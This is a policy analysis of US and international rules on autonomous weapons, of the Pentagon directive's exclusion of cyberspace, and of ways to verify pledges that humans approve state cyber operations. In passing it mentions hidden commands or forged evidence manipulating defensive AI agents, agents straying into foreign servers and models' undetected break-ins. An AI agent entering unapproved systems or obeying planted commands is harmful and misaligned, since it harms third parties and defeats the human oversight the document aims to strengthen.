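If a hosting company ignores every request, a military may want to enter the server, perhaps with software that picks its own targets. The Pentagon has had a policy on weapons that pick their own targets since 2012, but it expressly excludes cyberspace. Governments have also discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, largely without addressing cyberspace.

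### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), treats a weapon as autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" on its own once switched on. A gun that shoots down missiles by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either one by one or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a given model.

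Every covered weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military has to test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get the operator's input. Operators also need clear procedures for switching the weapon off.

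Most new autonomous weapons also need a senior review. They require approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff both before formal development and before use in the field. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

Three main kinds of weapon skip the senior review but still have to meet the other requirements:

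- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles by intercepting fast or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of electronic attack

### Does it require a human in the loop?

Many people, including senior officers, have believed that the directive requires a person to authorize each attack. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize the engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong" the following year. A four-star general had made much the same mistake. As recently as June 2026, a Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For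 Debate* cited the directive and said that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

The directive requires human judgment, but that judgment can come hours before the attack. CSIS gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles for up to nine hours, waits for signals from a radar it recognizes, and attacks the source. A commander who knows the Harpy well and sends it over an area that contains only enemy radars has pre-authorized its strikes, and may have exercised appropriate judgment even though nobody approved the strike on any particular radar.

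The senior review doesn't change that, because the officials approve a type of weapon, not each use of it. So even if the directive covered cyberspace, it would fall short of the strict rule, which requires a named person to approve each external response.

### Why cyberspace is missing

The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), did not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". The 2023 text excludes "cyberspace capabilities", a term at least as broad.

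Officials have said little about the reasons for the 2012 exclusion. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* linked it to the Pentagon's wish to respond faster and its shortage of specialists, but this was the reporter's interpretation. The article cited Plan X, a program to build a command system for cyber operations, whose managers asked bidders how a mission could continue autonomously "if communications are lost or degraded". By contrast, the 2012 directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on drones not start choosing targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators.

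In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, said that several other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department hadn't thought it necessary to include such systems in this one. This explanation is reasonable if those policies require similar testing and review, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

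### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum doesn't mention the cyberspace exclusion, but it orders a classified annex, so the government could set rules for cyber agents without publishing them.

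In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the Pentagon's pace and warned that an adversary might deliberately manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into harming civilians or allies, to get the host country to close its bases to American forces, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The letter was about physical weapons, but hidden commands could turn a defensive AI agent against an ally in much the same way.

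CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider definition, so that the directive would cover the software that chooses targets for drones as well as the drones themselves. The definition would include any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Those words could describe an agent that wipes a server, but the paper is about software that directs weapons on a battlefield. The wider definition would make no difference to cyber agents unless the Pentagon also deleted the directive's exclusion of cyberspace.

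Congress may also write the senior review into law. A Senate committee's version of the annual defense bill would do so, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon to collect data on failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The records required by the Senate version would be valuable for cyber agents, since Anthropic took months to discover its models' break-ins. But if Congress passes the review with its present scope, the exclusion of cyberspace may become harder to remove.

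### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts or bans weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto. A group of government experts has been discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the convention since 2017.

In drafts from 2024 and 2025, the group described a lethal autonomous weapon roughly as a combination of one or more weapons and technological components that can select and engage a target without human intervention. This wording neither includes nor excludes software that acts only on networks. A program that drowned people by opening a dam's gates might qualify if states agreed that code can be a weapon, but one that deletes malware from a university's server would hardly count as lethal. The group's 2019 principles mention cyber security only as protection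 that autonomous weapons need against hacking.

A more important limit here is that the convention applies mainly to armed conflict, whereas most external responses take place in peacetime. Even a strict treaty that named cyberspace would probably not cover state A's entry into the university's server in state C, unless the attack on A's hospitals was part of a war.

In November 2026 the member states met in Geneva for a five-day review conference, where many wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* may overstate the support slightly, since Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

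Løvold (2026), who wants a treaty, recounts the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Under the text as it stood at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the experts were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone. Under the final text, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding.

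The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate leaves room to discuss cyberspace, but adding it would make consensus even harder. The United States and Russia both run offensive cyber operations, and either could block a text that restricted those operations.

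### Do other rules fill the gap?

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy comes closest to covering cyberspace. The United States launched it in February 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, though not China or Russia. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee military AI with "high-consequence applications", which include weapons but aren't limited to them. Militaries should also test their systems, train staff not to trust them too much, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

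The declaration doesn't exclude cyberspace, so it should apply to a military agent that breaks into foreign servers. But it isn't legally binding, and it doesn't require a person to approve any particular action. It also covers only armed forces, which leaves out the FBI, the Japanese police and private companies.

The voluntary norms from the UN's cyber talks cover what states do in cyberspace, whichever agency does it, but they set no standard for how much a state may leave to software. Diplomats in those talks have barely mentioned automatic responses.

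Legal reviews of new weapons cover cyberspace more fully. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party but reviews its weapons, and its Air Force has explicitly required reviews of cyber capabilities since 2011. Such a review can flag a worm that can't be directed at a specific target. It is less useful for an AI agent, because the agent's behavior depends on its instructions and on what it finds, and lawyers can't assess a server that nobody has discovered yet.

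The remaining rules are classified, such as the 2018 memorandum on approving US cyber operations. They may be strict, in some cases stricter than Directive 3000.09, but from what is public, they mainly set out who may authorize an operation. The directive addresses whether a weapon works well enough for anyone to use it. A defense secretary could therefore properly authorize an operation that uses an agent nobody had tested against forged evidence. Classified rules also can't reassure other governments, which aren't allowed to read them.

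### Is the exclusion justified?

The directive already covers force that is neither lethal nor kinetic, such as radar jamming. It exempts weapons that use such force against objects from the senior review, but still requires testing and human judgment. Most cyber operations don't kill anyone either, which is one argument for excluding them from the directive. But if the directive treats radar jammers correctly, the same reasoning supports lighter rules for cyber tools rather than a full exclusion.

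The need for speed is a stronger argument, because nobody can approve each blocked connection. The directive already addresses this problem in missile defense. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles on its own, under supervision, does not need a senior review. This exemption covers only intercepting an attack, so a weapon that automatically bombed the airfield the missiles came from would need the review. For physical weapons, then, the Pentagon already makes a distinction close to the one between blocking a cyberattack and entering the attacker's server.

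Supporters of the exclusion can also argue that without it, the definitions would cover ordinary security software. Antivirus software selects a file and deletes it without human approval, which resembles selecting and engaging a target. The directive does exempt systems that aren't weapons, but lawyers would have to apply that exemption to thousands of programs.

The most serious objection is that cyber tools change too quickly for this kind of review. A tool may depend on a flaw that the manufacturer fixes next week, and its operators may rewrite it several times during one operation. The senior review is so demanding that, according to CSIS, no part of the Pentagon had attempted it in the directive's first ten years. If a review took six months, many tools would be useless before officials approved them.

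Cyberattacks can cause physical damage, as Stuxnet did when it wrecked centrifuges in Iran. Yet this directive would require two senior reviews for an autonomous drone built to destroy a pumping station and neither review for an autonomous program built to make the pumps destroy themselves, even though the effect on people who depend on the water would be similar.

On balance, the reasons for the exclusion justify leaving out software that defends the Pentagon's own networks, but not agents like those the Army wants from its ECHOTRIBBLE program, which would navigate other people's systems on their own.

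### What a narrower exclusion would change

The Pentagon could keep the exclusion for cyber tools that stay on its own systems, or on systems whose owners have agreed, and apply the directive to all others. Deleting the exclusion alone could still let some tools avoid senior review. Wiping a server could count as non-lethal, non-kinetic force against an object, which is exempt from that review, and an agent that only reads files might not be using "force" at all. The new text would have to cover any tool that enters someone else's computer without permission, even if it uses no force.

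Most of the existing requirements have a fairly natural equivalent.

| Requirement for a physical weapon | Equivalent for an agent that enters other people's computers |
|---|---|
| Stay within the intended time and area | An end date and a list of permitted machines |
| Stop or ask the operator if it can't | Stop at any machine that isn't on the list |
| Pass tests against an enemy who adapts | Resist hidden commands, forged evidence and false notices about who owns a server |
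| Go through a new review after a substantial change | Do the same after a change of AI model or a new kind of target |
| Have clear procedures for switching it off | A halt that also stops any copies running on foreign servers |

The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons would matter most. An agent that enters only the machines an operator has selected would be semi-autonomous and wouldn't need the senior review. An agent sent after "the gang's servers" would be autonomous, because that phrase describes a class of targets, like a model of tank. Commanders who wanted a new tool quickly would then have good reason to choose one that requires a person to select the machines.

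To meet the strict rule, the Pentagon would have to go further and either ban autonomous external responses or require a named person to approve each one. A less drastic version could keep the senior review for agents that choose their own targets, but let the officials approve a family of tools together with the process for updating and retesting them, as CSIS suggested for weapons that use machine learning. The officials could also publish how many waivers the deputy secretary grants, since almost any need in cyberspace can look urgent.

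Someone would have to do the extra testing, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its main operational testing office by two-thirds. The change would also bind only the Defense Department, so the companies in the August 2026 program could still use agents that had never gone through such a review.

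## How a pledge of human approval could be checked

Even if the Pentagon applied its weapons rules to cyber agents, other governments could not easily confirm it. When state A shuts down the hackers' program on the university's server in state C, the university's logs record a login, a few commands and the time. The logs look the same whether a minister spent an hour on the decision or nobody in A's government knew about it.

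Drones pose the same problem. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. As Kallenborn (2025) recounts in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, the head of Turkey's defense industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. The difference between the two accounts may be a single setting in the drone's software. Inspecting the software beforehand wouldn't solve the problem. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that militaries would find such an inspection far too intrusive, and could load a different version soon after the inspectors left.

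### The nuclear statement of 2024

The closest precedent for a pledge of human approval concerns nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before.

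The promise required nothing new of the United States, which had already made the same commitment on its own, as Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* explains. Few leaders would want to hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons anyway. An expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) thought that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". And because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, the promise doesn't slow anyone's daily work.

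Even so, China was reluctant at first. According to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, the White House had said that China refused to limit such decisions to humans. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024, two months before Lima, China didn't sign a non-binding document, produced at a summit in Seoul, that called for human control over nuclear weapons. A similar pledge for cyber operations would be harder to obtain, because states carry out these operations constantly and automation would make them faster and cheaper.

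The nuclear pledge is no easier to verify than a cyber pledge would be. The readout doesn't define human control or mention inspections, and neither country is likely to let the other examine its nuclear command system. A president who ordered a launch six minutes after a computer's warning, without questioning it, would arguably have kept the promise. Biden also complained in Lima about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, but the readout doesn't connect this complaint to human control.

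### What an approval would have to contain

A pledge that requires "human approval" without defining it would be easy to keep but would achieve little. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, found this weakness in the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The directive relied on an operator "selecting" the target, but didn't explain whether the operator had to point at something on a screen or could just say "Go". Gubrud and Altmann proposed that a commander must have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire.

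No official could meet that standard literally in cyberspace, because nobody can interpret network traffic until software has processed it. A more realistic standard would require some evidence that didn't come through the software proposing the operation, such as an informant's report or an answer from the hosting company.

SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm, broke human control over weapons down into who exercises it, over what, when and how. For external responses, an approval worth pledging would meet roughly these conditions:

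- One named official decides, is free to refuse, and answers for the result.
- The official sees the evidence about who owns the computer, what else it may be doing, and why asking the owner isn't enough.
- The approval is as specific about machines, commands and dates as the KV Botnet warrant, and it lapses early if the facts change, for example because the server turns out to belong to a hospital.

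### Twelve minutes each

An approval can meet all these conditions and still be a formality. Suppose that agencies submit 200 packages a day and five officials share them equally. Each official would have 40 packages to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves 12 minutes per package without breaks. If both directors of the American program had to sign all 200, each would have 2.4 minutes per package.

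In twelve minutes, an official can read a summary but hardly has time to phone a hosting company. If a proper review takes an hour, the five officials can handle 40 packages a day, and reviewing all 200 would take 25 officials. Outsiders could do this calculation if a state published how many packages it approved and how many officials reviewed them, though the state could inflate the second number by listing officials who never see a package.

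Experiments support Margulies's concern that such officials would trust the software too much. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers decide whether people in briefly shown images were enemies or civilians, and whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 percent.

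Experts also defer to mistaken automated suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, tested 27 radiologists with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 20 percent correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

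Training may help. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew the most were more balanced in how much they relied on it.

None of these studies tested officials reviewing cyber operations, who would have more than a few seconds and could ask colleagues. But a government could test its own officials by slipping faulty packages in among the real ones, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that their screeners check. If officials approved seven of ten faulty packages, the government would know that their approval was a weak safeguard. It would be tempted, however, to publish the result only if it was good, or to make the planted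 mistakes obvious.

### Laws, commissions and keys

Other governments can learn from published doctrine and domestic law what A's officials are supposed to do. Britain's National Cyber Force published a primer on its operations in 2023, and Herpig writes that the outgoing head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, presented it as a benchmark. But a government can make secret exceptions, for example in a classified annex like the one Trump ordered in June.

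Law is stronger evidence than doctrine if officials face punishment for breaking it. Gubrud and Altmann propose that each country penalize violations and require soldiers and citizens to report them and refuse to take part. An operator who discovered a secret program for automatic strikes could then report it as a crime, which is easier than leaking a policy. Such a law would be weak evidence in a country that jails whistleblowers.

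An independent commission like Japan's provides better evidence, because people outside the agency see the application before the operation starts. The agency can still describe its targets vaguely or call every case an emergency, and foreign governments have to trust commissioners whom A appointed. Publishing the commission's refusals would help. If it had refused none of 500 applications, outsiders would suspect that its review was a formality, although the agency might have submitted only good applications.

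A could also build the rule into its equipment. Gubrud and Altmann suggest making weapons that work only with physical keys, which the responsible operator and commander must personally control. In the cyber equivalent, all of A's foreign operations would go through a gateway that connects only to addresses an official has signed with such a key.

This would protect A from its own software's mistakes even if nobody else checked. It would prove much less to other governments, because an official could leave the key plugged in all night, or a second team could work from rented servers and never use the gateway. Inspectors have no way to count a country's laptops as they can count the missile launchers at a base.

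### Sealed records

The most promising proposal lets A keep its records secret but prevents it from changing them later. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string.

Gubrud and Altmann designed their version for armed drones. The control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. A "glass box", so called because its hardware and software would be open to inspection, would store the time and a digital fingerprint of this recording. A second box on the drone would store the same fingerprint and the time of firing. An international organization would collect the fingerprints and could later ask for the recordings they came from.

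Suppose A applied this to the university's server, with a registry in a neutral country.

| Time | What A does | What others can see |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | An official approves stopping one program on the server, by midnight at the latest | Nothing |
| 14:06 | A's system seals the approval and sends the fingerprint to the registry | 64 characters and the time they arrived |
| 14:20 | An operator logs in and stops the program | A login in the university's logs |
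| Three weeks later | C complains, and A gives investigators the sealed record | The record |
| The same day | Nothing | Whether the record produces the fingerprint the registry received at 14:06 |

If the fingerprints match, the record existed 14 minutes before the login and nobody has altered it since, so A can't have invented the approval after C complained. The record should also include a long random number. Without one, C could guess likely approvals, naming its own server and each of A's known officials, and check whether any guess's fingerprint is on the registry's list.

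A match doesn't prove that a person made the decision, because software could have filled in the form. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove a particular person gave a command. Video of the official at work makes forgery harder, but video has become much easier to fake since they wrote in 2013.

A could also seal approvals for 500 servers every morning, let its software enter any of them, and open only the matching record if somebody complained. Altmann suggests inspectors could choose some events at random, as well as those in dispute. If the registry could open ten of A's 500 records at random, it would probably find several approvals for servers that A never entered. But intelligence agencies would resist random openings, since each one could expose an operation that nobody had noticed.

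The most serious loophole is an operation that A never registers. Investigators can examine a crashed drone, and A would have had to register its drones in advance, but an intrusion has no serial number. If C finds an intrusion that matches nothing in the registry, A can deny involvement, and C must again work out who was responsible.

A could narrow this loophole by leaving the fingerprint in a file on every server it enters. The university would see only a meaningless string, but C could ask the registry whether it had received that fingerprint. A criminal might copy a published fingerprint to frame A, but the record behind it would name a different target. However, the file would only help identify operations that A was willing to admit to.

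Publishing fingerprints also carries some risk. In cyberspace, A's rivals could infer from 300 new fingerprints in one night that something was about to happen, though Altmann argues that even a stolen database of fingerprints would provide no useful intelligence about attacks on a battlefield. A could instead publish a single fingerprint every hour to cover all of that hour's approvals, even if there were none. That would hide the number of approvals, but an operation might have to wait up to an hour to start.

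Altmann expects the technical costs to be negligible, because militaries already record remote attacks and the software exists. Ways of cheating still need systematic study, and nobody seems to have tried the scheme on cyber operations. Two governments could start without a treaty by agreeing on a trusted intermediary to hold the fingerprints and confirm, when asked, that a record was genuine.

### What speed gives away

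If A enters the server seven seconds after an attack begins, no official can have assessed that attack first. Altmann and Kallenborn both treat very fast reactions as a sign that a weapon is acting on its own. Similarly, if A entered 300 unrelated servers within ten minutes, five officials couldn't have reviewed them one by one in that time.

But an official might have approved the response a week earlier, naming the malware and the kind of machine. A could clear itself by opening that record. If A had no such record, the seven seconds would be strong evidence that it had broken its pledge.

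A slow response doesn't prove that a person approved it. C usually doesn't know when A noticed the attack, so a response two days later may have come seconds after A's software detected it. A could also program its software to wait 40 minutes before responding. This would fool outsiders, but A would lose much of the speed it wanted from automation. The pledge would also keep part of its benefit, because the other government would have 40 minutes in which to call.

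Software left behind after a cyber operation is less useful than a drone as evidence of whether a human approved the action. Kallenborn notes that a drone that cannot receive commands very probably acted on its own. Malware with no connection to its makers also acts on its own once it is running, but an official may have approved its release against that particular server.

### Explaining an operation by phone

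C could also ask A what happened. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't specify who would staff the AI channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A defensive agent that strayed into a Chinese server seems a natural subject for the channel, but an agent's deliberate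 response might not be, because the sender wouldn't think anything had gone wrong.

A good answer shows that somebody in A's government knows about the operation and takes responsibility for it. It doesn't show that this person knew beforehand, since the duty officer could be reading out a summary the software wrote a minute ago. C should therefore ask for the number of the sealed record during the call and check it with the registry. If A needed three days to find out whether the operation was its own, C could reasonably doubt that anyone had approved it, though the delay might also mean that the duty officer wasn't cleared to know about it.

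### Why keep a pledge that nobody can check?

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no form of oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. A new inspection system for cyber operations therefore looks unlikely for now.

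States sometimes keep such agreements anyway. Gubrud and Altmann write that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and on dumdum bullets, which expand in the body, without any compliance measures. Armies can manage without either weapon, but a government under attack may find it much harder to do without a fast response.

Fear of cheating could also undo the pledge. Altmann argues that a state that secretly kept a banned weapon could fatally attack a partner that had given it up, so even honest states would be tempted to keep some of these weapons. This applies less to human approval of external responses, because a state that honors the pledge can still defend its own networks at full speed if a rival cheats. It can therefore accept weaker checks than it would for nuclear missiles.

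The best reason for governments to keep the pledge is that they want control over their own software. No minister wants to learn from a foreign ambassador, for example, that one of the government's software agents has disabled a hospital. This reason is weakest in a crisis, when other countries most need the pledge to hold, because officials then fear being too slow more than making a mistake.

A state that cheats also has to rely on the silence of everyone who builds and runs the system. If it is caught, its reputation could suffer. Wan and colleagues argue that the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions damages the reputation of countries that use them, including those that never signed it. Russia and Ukraine have both used them anyway.

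Sealed records also let an honest state answer false accusations. But A may be unable to open a whole record, because it describes the evidence, which may reveal an informant or a flaw that A still uses elsewhere. If A sealed each part of the record separately, it could open the time, the official's name and the target while keeping the evidence closed. C would then learn that somebody had approved the operation, but not whether they had good grounds.

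Waiting to open the records solves the problem less well here than on a battlefield. Altmann expects states to open their records within about a year, when the information no longer affects the fighting, but a spy agency may use the same access for much longer. Records also can't show that A has no other system that strikes automatically.

### The openings of late 2026

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That wording covers much more than nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

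Entering one university's server would hardly count as a major military operation, and "involved" could mean anything from approving each target to switching the system on. Bessent mentioned cyberattacks only to argue that American AI companies need to stay ahead of the dangerous Chinese models behind some of them. As in Lima, cyber operations came up as a grievance and not as something the pledge would cover.

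Britain's proposal is broader. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain wants to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

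The announcement, which followed an attack on Britain's welfare department that Burnham suspects AI tools made possible, discusses cyber security only as defense at home. It promises a review of government defenses and more money for AI-powered ones. It doesn't mention what a state's own software may do in other countries' networks, and the guardrails on openness and independent checks cover the companies that develop AI, not the agencies that use it.

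Two of the guardrails would still help in checking a pledge of human approval. If governments had to report incidents as quickly as developers, A would have to tell C about a stray agent before C found it. Independent experts could test whether an agent stops at an unapproved server, without seeing any operation it had carried out. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, so other governments could still ask for both guardrails.
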